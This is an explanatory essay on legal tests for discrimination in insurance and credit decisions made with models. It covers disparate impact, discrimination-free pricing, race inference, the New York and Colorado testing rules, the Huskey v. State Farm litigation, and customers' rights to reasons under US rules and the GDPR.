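The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, and courts have applied it to home insurance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that a claimant under the Act must show a statistical disparity, a specific policy, and a causal connection between them. These requirements come from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that confirmed disparate-impact claims in housing. The Supreme Court required causation so that firms would not be liable for disparities they did not create. It also feared that liability based on statistics alone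 would push firms towards racial quotas.

The firm then has to justify the policy, usually by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between the groups. European courts ask similar questions but require the firm to prove that its practice was necessary, so the firm bears more of the burden of ruling out alternatives. US federal agencies retreated from disparate impact in 2026, though private claimants can still rely on it under some statutes.

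Suppose a home insurer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, it accepts 80 per cent of the applicants it classes as low-risk and 30 per cent of those it classes as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants | 600 | 300 |
| Low-risk acceptances (80%) | 480 | 240 |
| High-risk applicants | 400 | 700 |
| High-risk acceptances (30%) | 120 | 210 |
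| **All acceptances** | **600** | **450** |

Group B's acceptance rate is 0.75 times group A's. US employment guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, so a claimant who applied that rule could show a disparity. If the insurer were equally likely to accept members of either group, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a billion samples of this size, so chance is a poor explanation. If only 40 people from each group had applied, and the insurer had accepted 24 from A and 18 from B, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap nearly one time in five.

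A regulator applying the American insurance standard would compare people with similar risk. Low-risk applicants have the same chance in both groups, as do high-risk applicants, so the regulator would find no unfair discrimination.

A court applying a disparate-impact test would start from the 600 people accepted from A and the 450 from B, and require the insurer to justify sorting people by risk. The insurer could probably do so, since telling good risks from bad is its business. The claimant could then propose alternatives. For example, if the insurer classes houses as high-risk because they are old, inspecting the roofs might move 150 of B's applicants into the low-risk class and none of A's. The insurer would then accept 525 people from B, raising the ratio to 0.875. Or it could accept half of all high-risk applicants, at a price that covers their claims, which would bring the totals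 to 680 from A and 590 from B. Either way, the insurer would still treat applicants with the same risk equally.

The regulator's comparison also depends on accurate risk classes. If an underwriter marks B's applicants as high-risk on a hunch, or a model learns to do so from years of such decisions, comparing people within each class will hide the discrimination. One sign of this is that B's high-risk customers cost the insurer much less in claims than A's, which probably means it has been putting too many of B's customers in that class. But the insurer can check only the customers it accepted, because people it turned away have no claims with it.

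### Why leaving out the protected trait is not enough

Examining a model's inputs does not reveal whether it will discriminate, the law professor Talia Gillis found in a 2022 article on lending that simulated loan pricing with data on real mortgages. She calls reliance on this kind of check the "input fallacy". Insurers accused of discrimination often rely on it when they reply that their model does not use race or sex as an input. Deleting proxies as well as the trait itself does not help much, because almost everything in a large dataset correlates slightly with race.

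Gillis adds that giving a model the protected trait can sometimes reduce disparities. For example, a year out of work might predict missed payments among men but not among women, many of whom were caring for children. A model without data on sex would give both lower scores. She concludes that regulators should examine outcomes, for instance by applying a lender's pricing rule to a fixed set of hypothetical borrowers and comparing what each group would pay.

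Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, set out the mathematics of the problem. Let *x* stand for the information an insurer may use, such as the customer's district, and *d* for the customer's protected group. The expected cost of a customer with both is μ(*x*,*d*). A model that sees only *x* will, if it predicts well, arrive at this price:

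μ(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*,*d*) P(*d*|*x*), summed over the groups *d*

P(*d*|*x*) is the share of group *d* among customers with characteristics *x*. The model's data don't include anyone's group, but its price still depends on how likely a customer from that district is to belong to each group.

The same four actuaries had proposed a remedy, the discrimination-free price. It replaces P(*d*|*x*) with P(*d*), the group's share of all customers:

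Σ μ(*x*,*d*) P(*d*), summed over the groups *d*

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size. A's members cost £400 a year in claims on average, and B's cost £600. The members live in two equally large districts, N and S, and the district itself has no effect on claims.

| | District N | District S |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's share (cost £400) | 20% | 80% |
| Group B's share (cost £600) | 80% | 20% |
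| Price from a model blind to group | £560 | £440 |
| Discrimination-free price | £500 | £500 |

The blind model charges 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = £560 in N and £440 in S. On average, A's members pay £464 and B's pay £536. Pricing by district therefore restores £72, more than a third, of the £200 difference that the insurer may not charge for directly. The formula weights both groups at one half in each district, so it gives £500 in both.

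The formula keeps real differences between districts. If bad roads in N added £100 to everyone's costs, the discrimination-free prices would be £600 in N and £500 in S. The blind model would charge £660 and £440, a difference of £220, of which £100 would reflect the roads and £120 would reflect who lives in each district.

The insurer can quote this price without knowing a customer's group, but it needs group data to build the model, because it cannot estimate μ(*x*,*d*) without knowing which past customers belonged to which group. An insurer that has avoided recording ethnicity, perhaps to look fair, cannot do the calculation. Researchers have tried to reduce the data required. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) presents a neural network that can learn from a portfolio in which only some customers' groups are known. *Discrimination-free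 Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) presents a method that uses group data deliberately scrambled to protect privacy.

Competition also makes insurers unlikely to adopt the formula unless a regulator requires it of all of them. If one insurer charges £500 everywhere while a rival uses the blind prices, customers in S will leave for the rival's £440. The first insurer will keep the customers in N, who pay £500 but cost £560 on average. In the United States, insurers could object that the formula breaks the cost standard, because N's customers do cost more on average than S's.

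Lindholm and colleagues show that requiring similar prices across groups, an obvious test of outcomes, can rule out a harmless price. In their artificial portfolio, one permitted factor, such as mileage, determines a customer's expected claims, and another affects only how widely claims vary around that expectation. Once an insurer knows both factors, the protected characteristic does not help it predict claims, so a price based on mileage involves no proxy discrimination. But the two factors correlate with the protected characteristic, at 0.1 and 0.9, so prices can still differ across groups.

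This price fails three standard tests of group fairness. "Statistical parity" requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. "Equalized odds" requires this among people who had the same claims. "Predictive parity" requires people who pay the same price to have the same pattern of claims, whatever their group. Statistical parity would also, oddly, stop an insurer from using mileage if its customers' mileage happened to correlate with the protected characteristic, while a rival with a different mix of customers could still use it.

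Lindholm and colleagues admit the portfolio is unrealistic, and they assume the insurer knows the true model, which no insurer does. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that failing such a test does not prove proxy discrimination. US courts already treat a disparity as only the first step in proving a claim.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

American insurers that want to test for racial disparities usually have to estimate race. The common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and on where people live. Suppose an applicant has a surname whose holders are 40 per cent Black and 60 per cent white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of its white residents. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 1.2 out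 of 1.8, or two-thirds. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

The estimate is wrong for many individuals. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the method relies heavily on the address and tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a law-firm summary, objects that BIFSG brings "a significant error rate" into the analysis.

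Such errors can change the result of a test. The home insurer in the earlier example accepted 600 people from A and 450 from B. If the method puts a random fifth of each group in the other, the people labelled A are 800 from A and 200 from B, and the insurer accepted 570 of these 1,000 people. It accepted 480 of those labelled B. The measured ratio is then 0.84 instead of 0.75, so the insurer passes the four-fifths rule even though its decisions are the same.

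Random errors like these make a disparity look smaller. But real errors are not random, and they can also exaggerate it. If the Black applicants whom the method labels white tend to live in richer districts and are more likely to be accepted, mislabelling them lowers the acceptance rate of the people still labelled Black. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the true gap is always larger than the measured one. Using the probabilities directly, instead of assigning each person to one group, avoids only some of the problem. The method does not work for disability or sexual orientation, which cannot be inferred from names and addresses.

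### New York's tests and the search for alternatives

New York's insurance regulator adopted a circular in July 2024 that turns the disparate-impact test into a routine for insurers. Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, describe it as unusual because insurers must carry out the assessment before they use a system, and not merely avoid a discriminatory result. It applies to underwriting and pricing with AI systems or outside consumer data. An insurer should go through these steps:

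1. Check whether the system or data has a disproportionate adverse effect on any protected class whose members the insurer can identify or reasonably infer. If there is no initial evidence of one, it can stop.
2. If there is, establish whether a legitimate and lawful reason explains the effect. If none does, change the system and start again.
3. If there is such a reason, search for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet the same business needs, and document the search. If one exists, adopt it and start again. If not, repeat the search at least once a year.

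The circular sets no statistical threshold. Insurers choose their own measures, preferably several, and are not expected to collect extra data from customers. The circular mentions surname geocoding as one possible method but does not endorse it.

The routine's result for the home insurer in the example depends on how the test is worded. In Gaul and Potesky's summary, the insurer looks for adverse effects on "similarly situated" customers. If that means customers of similar risk, the insurer finds no effect and can stop. Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024), a consumer organisation's response to the draft, describes a broader test that also covers effects on "insureds of a protected class". Under that wording, the gap between 600 and 450 would count as an adverse effect, and the insurer would have to go on to the steps on reasons and alternatives.

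The most significant difference between New York's approach and ordinary litigation is that the insurer has to look for alternatives. In a US court the claimant has to propose one, which is hard without access to the model or the data behind it. Mayer Brown (2024), another law-firm summary, describes the insurer's search as an ongoing requirement that covers alternative variables as well as methods.

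Such searches can be expected to succeed fairly often because, as Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but affect groups differently. Changing the inputs, the training data or just the random starting point produces a different model, and developers may never have compared how these models affect each group. Black and colleagues conclude that firms should have a duty to search, since they can do so at little cost while building the model.

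Choosing between models is difficult when the fairer one is slightly worse. If a model predicts claims 1 per cent less accurately but raises the acceptance ratio from 0.75 to 0.85, New York lets the insurer judge first whether that model "reasonably" meets the insurer's needs. An apparent improvement may also be luck. A developer who tries 500 models on the same 2,000 applicants will find some that look fair only on those applicants, so the models need to be compared on fresh data. US insurers also worry that choosing a model because of its racial effects might itself look like disparate treatment, even if no individual's race enters the price.

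### Colorado's unfinished test

Colorado tried to set exact numbers for showing discrimination. Under its 2021 statute (SB21-169), insurers' outside data and models are judged by their results. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) requires the insurance commissioner to make rules by which insurers can show that they have tested for unfair discrimination "to the extent practicable". Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race or any other protected characteristic, and they must be given a reasonable time to correct a model that fails.

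In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The draft covered only race and ethnicity, although the statute protects several other characteristics. An insurer would estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG and then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. It could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

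For refusals, the insurer would have to test further if a difference in approval rates was at least five percentage points and statistically significant, with a *p*-value below 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause. For premiums, the insurer would have to test further if the difference was significant and the group's price per $1,000 of cover was at least 5 per cent above the average for all policies. That average includes the group itself, so the group could pay over 5 per cent more than other customers without triggering further tests. If half the customers paid $2.08 and half paid $1.92, the higher price would be only 4 per cent above the average of $2.00, but more than 8 per cent above the lower price.

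In further testing, the insurer would look for the factor responsible by running one regression of its decisions on all the factors it used, then another with estimated race added. If the weight on any piece of outside data changed, that data counted as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer had to correct the problem.

This resembles a test for proxies but would probably miss some obvious ones. Suppose the clothes-shop card from the earlier example signalled race instead of sex. The insurer charges cardholders £420 and everyone else £580, and the disadvantaged group pays £564 on average. That is nearly 13 per cent above the overall average of £500, so the insurer must test the card. But the card completely explains the prices, so adding race to the regression leaves the card's weight at £160, and the card passes. If the regression had predicted *claims* instead of prices,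 adding race would have reduced the card's weight to zero and shown that it was a pure proxy.

The draft could also fail a harmless factor because it set no minimum for the change in weight. In real data, the weights nearly always shift a little when an analyst adds a correlated variable. Insurers' models are usually more complicated than a regression, which makes small, meaningless shifts more likely.

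Colorado has not adopted the draft or any other quantitative test. On 10 June 2026, almost five years after the statute took effect, the state reissued a bulletin that excuses life, motor and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts one, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended its governance rules for life insurers to motor and health insurers in October 2025. These insurers must therefore have a documented system for preventing unfair discrimination, but the state has not specified how large a disparity is too large.

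### The objection from risk-based pricing

Insurers object that outcome tests penalise accurate pricing. If groups differ in average risk, accurate prices will differ too, and state law requires prices to follow cost. To equalise the acceptance totals in the example without changing how it assesses risk, the home insurer would have to accept 360 of B's 700 high-risk applicants (51 per cent) but still only 30 per cent of A's. It would then be treating people of similar risk differently because of their group.

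However, no disparate-impact test described here requires equal totals. The insurer may keep the gap if risk justifies it and nobody can identify a comparable method with a smaller gap. The real conflict is limited to alternatives that are fairer but less accurate. A court might then have to decide how much accuracy an insurer should give up, which an insurance commissioner may already have considered when approving its rates.

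Insurers have taken the objection to court. In 2013 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) refused to exempt risk-based insurance decisions from its rule on disparate impact. One trade association argued that state laws set the criteria insurers may use, so their underwriting and rating cannot be grounds for disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court Rules in Favor of HUD in Disparate Impact Rule Case* (2023) reports that the association lost. The court noted that the rule does not require insurers to collect data on protected characteristics, because the claimant must first prove the effect. In a separate challenge, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) called the liability of home insurers for risk-based decisions a "longstanding and difficult question" and also ruled against the insurers.

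The objection is weaker when the dispute is not about risk. An insurer that pays some customers' valid claims more slowly than others' cannot easily defend the delay as accurate pricing.

### What claimants can prove from outside

*Huskey v. State Farm* is about such delays. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of her claim for storm damage. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the case in March 2023. They allege that the company uses algorithmic tools to flag possible fraud, and that these tools subject Black customers to more scrutiny.

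Neither woman could see how the company handled claims internally, so their lawyers relied on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. White customers reported that the company dealt with 39 per cent of their claims within a month, compared with 30 per cent for Black customers. Black customers were more likely to report that the company had asked them for extra material (64 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of white customers). They were also more likely to report needing at least three dealings with staff (58 per cent, compared with 49 per cent), though chance could explain that difference more easily than the others. Wynn also compared her claim with her white neighbour's. The same storm damaged both homes, and both owners filed claims with State Farm on the same day, but Wynn's took about three months longer.

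State Farm objected to the survey, partly because it might not have accounted for factors other than race. This is a serious objection because, if Black respondents had larger or more complicated claims, the gap might shrink or vanish when similar claims are compared, as it does within each risk class in the acceptance example. State Farm also complained that the lawsuit referred only to an "unspecified combination" of tools.

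In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case continue. The parties had not yet exchanged evidence, so the homeowners needed only a plausible account, and she had to accept their factual allegations as true. She found that the survey suggested a disparity, that the use of algorithms to process claims was a specific enough policy, and that the known tendency of fraud-detection models towards bias made a causal link plausible. She dismissed claims under two other provisions of the Act because the delays had not made the homes unavailable and because binding precedent excludes insurers from the rule on housing finance.

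State Farm had also argued that the case conflicted with Illinois insurance law, so the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred it. The judge rejected this argument for now because Illinois law does not require or condone slower claims handling for Black customers. But she left State Farm free to raise it again if the case came to depend on whether its practices were actuarially sound. That could happen if the homeowners prove a disparity, since State Farm says it will then offer a business justification.

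Getting evidence about the tools has been much harder. In a February 2024 order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge observed that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first stage of evidence-gathering to algorithmic tools that separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, and told the parties to begin by identifying them. State Farm wanted to confine this stage to machine learning and AI, but the judge refused because other algorithmic tools might do the same job.

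In the latest ruling among the court documents in that record, dated 14 January 2025, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert granted State Farm a protective order and largely denied the homeowners' request to compel further disclosure (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The court had paused the homeowners' subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the software firms Salesforce and Duck Creek, while State Farm's request for the order was pending. Gilbert granted the order without prejudice, so the homeowners can ask again. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the case began, and no court has decided whether State Farm discriminated.

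*Huskey* suggests that outsiders can show enough to start a case but may struggle to win it. Customers can compare experiences and survey one another, but they cannot connect any pattern they find to a particular model without the company's records. A regulator's tests may not help them either. Colorado's statute, for example, keeps confidential the documents that insurers give the state and bars their use as evidence in private civil cases.

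### Is a model easier to test than a person?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues base their argument for algorithms on the ability to rerun them, so they would see the missing records as the main problem. They distinguish the algorithm that screens applicants from the process that trained it. In training, people choose the outcome to predict, the data to learn from and the inputs to allow. For example, a fraud model trained to predict which claims staff investigated will reproduce their suspicions, while one trained on proven fraud may not. An investigator with good records can examine each of these choices, but an underwriter has no comparable record of how she learned to judge risks.

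Investigators can run experiments on people too. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more replies than similar ones with Black-sounding names. The method showed discrimination across the labour market, but each employer received only a few CVs, which is seldom enough to prove a case against one firm. An investigator can put 100,000 fictitious applicants through a model in an afternoon, and neither fatigue nor suspicion of a test will affect the results.

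Changing one input at a time has limits. A pricing model that never receives race will quote the same price for applicants who differ only in race. If the investigator changes the applicant's district from N to S, the price falls from £560 to £440, but she cannot tell from this alone whether the model is responding to bad roads or to who lives there. To find out, she needs data on claims and group membership, just as she would if a clerk had taken the prices from a printed table.

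Rerunning a model also reproduces only the model's part of a decision. The homeowners in *Huskey* allege that when an algorithm flags a claim, employees treat the customer with more suspicion and less courtesy. An investigator with the software and the data could establish whether the algorithm flagged Black customers more often. The investigator would also have to question the staff to learn why Wynn needed at least 50 dealings with State Farm.

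## What reasons must a refused or surcharged customer be given?

Unlike the homeowners in *Huskey*, most customers never sue, and they know only what the firm must tell them. The required explanation depends on the type of business, where the firm got its information and, in Europe, whether a person took part in the decision.

An explanation can serve four purposes. The delivery driver, for example, got ten points (four for her age, three for her postcode and three for a speeding conviction), which put her over the insurer's limit of eight. If the conviction belongs to another driver with the same name, an explanation helps her correct the error. If it is hers, an explanation can help her improve her chances next time, perhaps by waiting until the conviction no longer counts. It can also help her contest the decision by arguing that she drives for work every day and has never had an accident.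 Finally, it can help her find out whether the insurer discriminated, since a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

A customer who is refused or surcharged needs different information depending on what she wants to do. To spot an error, such as a conviction wrongly recorded against her, she only needs to see the facts on file. To improve her chances, she has to know how much each fact counted. To detect discrimination, she also needs to know how the insurer treated other people.

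### The principal reasons for refusing credit

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. It cannot simply reply that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. But if she accepts a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan or a higher interest rate, Regulation B does not count it as an adverse action, so the lender does not owe her reasons.

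The lender must disclose its principal reasons, the factors that contributed most to the decision. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

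The reasons a lender may give depend on how it made the decision. If it used a scoring system, it may cite only factors in that system and may not leave out any principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

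Many lenders combine scoring with human judgment. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 50 and has a loan officer review everyone else. The officer gives applicants who score 70 or more a final check, and weighs up those between 50 and 69, whose scores are inconclusive. The lender must give an applicant refused with a score of 45 reasons from the scoring system. If the officer refuses someone who scored 75, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the system had scored the same factors. For an applicant refused with a score of 60, the lender must give reasons from both the scoring system and the officer's review.

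The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have hoped for more detail. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history that lists a *short* residence in the area and a *recent* change of job among its examples of useful reasons. Most people could guess what "length of residence" means, but "number of credit accounts" might mean too many or too few, and an applicant who guesses wrong could make her position worse.

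The Senate report on the 1976 amendments also mentions the aims of letting applicants correct mistaken information and discouraging discrimination by making lenders explain themselves.

### What the withdrawn circulars added

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm, and cannot excuse themselves by saying the model is too opaque to understand. On this view, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot identify the reasons for the refusals.

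Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for lenders to tick. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason if their model had relied on something else. If a model counted an applicant's profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inaccurate. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

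The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted existing law, so withdrawing them didn't change lenders' legal obligations. The Act still requires specific reasons, and applicants can still sue lenders that don't give them. In August 2026 the commentary still required accurate reasons and made no exception for complex models. The instructions for the sample forms still don't let lenders simply tick the closest reason listed. According to the CFPB, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

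The 2022 circular's main point therefore still holds under the rules it interpreted. The 2023 circular's demand for detail is easier to challenge, because lenders can now argue that "purchasing history" is as specific as "length of residence", which the commentary accepts. An applicant could answer that a purchasing history contains thousands of facts and a length of residence only one. Her argument seems stronger if the model scored a particular kind of purchase, because the lender has to describe the factor it actually scored. But the CFPB no longer tells lenders this, and a court might disagree.

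### Credit reports and the first insurance price

Regulation B does not cover insurance. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers both lenders and insurers, but only when they use a consumer report, meaning information about a person from an outside agency such as a credit bureau. A firm must notify the customer if it takes adverse action "based in whole or in part on" such a report. In insurance, adverse action means a refusal, a cancellation, an increase in any charge or a worse term. The notice must identify the agency and tell the customer that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. This duty applies whether a clerk read the report or a model processed it. The provision does not require a notice if the firm relied only on the application form and its own records.

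Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the notice must also include any credit score the firm used, the range of possible scores, the date of the score and who supplied it. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) explains that the firm must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit checks is one of them. These factors explain the score but not necessarily the decision. A lender might refuse someone with a fair score mainly because of her income, which is not part of a credit score. The CFPB's commentary therefore says listing the key factors does not satisfy Regulation B.

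Insurers may not have to disclose their scores, because the Act defines a credit score as one that predicts "certain credit behaviors, including default". Insurers often use credit data to predict claims instead.

The duty to report an "increase" in price was harder to apply to new customers, who have no earlier price for comparison. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question, among others, in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which covered disputes with two insurers. Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it thought a first price could not be an increase. GEICO had offered Ajene Edo a policy at more than its lowest rates, but sent him no notice because he would have got the same offer with a "neutral" credit score, one that ignored his credit history.

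The Court held that the first price a customer is charged can count as an increase. It accepted the government's analogy with a petrol station owner who charges drivers he dislikes more than the posted price, which is an increase even on their first visit. But the Court required a notice only if the credit report had made the price higher than the customer would have paid with a neutral score. GEICO therefore did not have to send Edo a notice. Safeco had misread the Act but had not been reckless, so it was not liable for a "willful" breach.

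The Court acknowledged that comparing a customer's price with the price for a neutral score leaves a loophole. Suppose an insurer charges $900 to a customer with a neutral score and $700 to one with an excellent credit record. It quotes $850 to an applicant with an excellent record because the credit bureau has mixed up her file with someone else's. The error costs her $150, but the insurer does not have to notify her because $850 is less than $900.

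The government wanted the comparison to be with the best possible score, which would have closed the loophole. The majority refused because only a minority of customers get the best rates, so insurers would have had to notify nearly everyone else, and people would have ignored the notices like junk mail. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that insurers choose their own neutral score and could set it so low that few customers would learn that their credit reports were costing them money. He added that an insurer that rejects everyone without a credit report would never have to send a notice about a high price, because without the report the applicant would have had no insurance at all. His objection is strong because the insurer need not notify an otherwise excellent customer, who has the most to gain from correcting an error.

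At renewal, the new premium is compared with the customer's previous one. If her credit report raises it from $850 to $880, the insurer must notify her, even though she still pays less than the neutral price. The insurer doesn't have to notify her if the premium stays at $850.

The customers in *Safeco* sought damages of $100 to $1,000 each, plus punitive damages. Many courts have read a 2003 amendment as ending private lawsuits over this notice, which leaves enforcement mainly to public agencies.

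### The facts behind an insurer's refusal

Some states require insurers to give reasons whether or not they used a credit report. Their laws follow the NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (Model Act 670). The requirement applies to an "adverse underwriting decision", which includes refusing or ending cover and placing a motor or home customer with an insurer that specialises in high risks.

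New Jersey enacted its version in 1985. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* (2023) requires the insurer to state its specific reasons in writing or tell the customer that she can request them. She has 90 business days to ask, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer. It must also send her the information that supports its reasons, with the names and addresses of the organisations that supplied it. The insurer may withhold some confidential information if it reasonably suspects fraud, and it may send medical details to a professional she chooses. Minnesota Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* requires the insurer to give its reasons in writing without waiting for a request.

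A refused driver can correct errors more easily with this information than with only a reason such as "driving record", because she would see which conviction the insurer had found and who had reported it. Under the model act, she can ask the insurer to correct its file, and it has 30 business days to do so or explain why not. If it refuses, she can add her own statement, which the insurer must include whenever it later discloses the disputed information.

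The model act gives less protection to customers who are insured but charged more. In motor and home insurance, a higher price counts as an adverse underwriting decision only if the insurer based it on information that differs from what the customer supplied. An insurer therefore owes no reasons to a driver who admits a conviction and is charged extra for it. The nurse's surcharge for requesting a quote after midnight probably doesn't count either, because the time of her request doesn't contradict anything she wrote on her form. Life and health insurers, by contrast, owe reasons whenever they offer cover at more than standard rates.

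The model act also leaves unclear how specific the reasons must be if a score determined the outcome. One commenter on the 2020 draft asked for clarification that citing a report or a risk-scoring model is not enough. The NAIC has not settled the point. Carlton Fields (2026), a law firm, reports that the NAIC dropped its plan for a new privacy model law and is revising a different model, on which it took comments until September 2026.

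Vendors often treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets, which makes it harder to give customers specific reasons. New York's insurance regulator says an insurer may not rely on the proprietary nature of a vendor's algorithm to justify giving vague ones.

Nevada's regulators proposed a compromise at an NAIC meeting in August 2026. A model's mathematics and weights would stay confidential, but consumers could learn that the insurer used a vendor's model and what data about them went into it. The delivery driver could then find out that a conviction counted against her, and have the record corrected if it was wrong. But she would not learn that the conviction was worth three points, so she could not tell whether she would pass without it.

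### Explaining a premium increase

Since June 2024, home and motor insurers in Washington State have had to explain any premium increase at renewal if the policyholder asks in writing, and they have 20 days to answer. This duty applies even when no credit report or disputed fact is involved, such as when the insurer has raised its prices for everyone. It does not help new customers, such as the nurse with her first quote.

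Washington adopted stronger rules on explaining premium increases on 2 July 2026, according to PIA Western Alliance's *Washington OIC Finalizes Updated Premium Change Transparency Requirements* (2026). From March 2027, insurers will have to disclose up to three primary reasons for an increase. The state also postponed a requirement for automatic notices until 2029, after insurers reported problems preparing for it. Under the May 2026 proposal, the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium change transparency* (2026), insurers would have to send these notices for increases of 10 per cent or more, at least 20 days before the new policy starts.

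The proposal requires explanations plain enough for an average policyholder to work out the "basic nature" of the increase. Insurers must give the actual primary reasons, including specific rating factors. The factors listed in the proposal include driving record, mileage, credit history, age, gender and marital status. Insurers remain liable if they delegate the explanations to another company, and breaches count as unfair and deceptive practices.

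In 2027, insurers will not have to say how much each reason changed the premium. Suppose a premium rises from $1,200 to $1,380, with $140 of the increase due to a general price rise, $25 to the customer's credit history and $15 to her mileage. The insurer could name all three without saying which mattered most, and she might spend a year improving her credit history to save $25. That fits poorly with one of the rule's original aims, which the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2023) described as helping customers manage their insurance costs. From 2029, explanations must include the percentage or dollar change in the premium, but the proposed wording does not clearly require a figure for each factor.

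An Oregon rule that took effect on 1 April 2026 requires insurers to explain premium increases on written request (ResourcePro, *Oregon Adopts New Rules Requiring Insurers to Explain Premium Increases*, 2026). The insurer must identify one to four rating factors whose effects each exceed 2 per cent of the current premium and are among the four largest in dollars. Customers can therefore be confident that the listed factors matter, but the rule works less well when many small changes add up. Six increases of 1.5 per cent each would raise a premium by 9 per cent without any of them passing the threshold. A model with two hundred inputs may produce more such increases than a table with ten.

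### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A person must request it, and the firm normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

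Dun & Bradstreet had not made the refusal itself. But under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, a legal summary on Mondaq explains, producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. The right to an explanation of the logic does not apply if the decision is not automated enough.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that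 earned the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the process was. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

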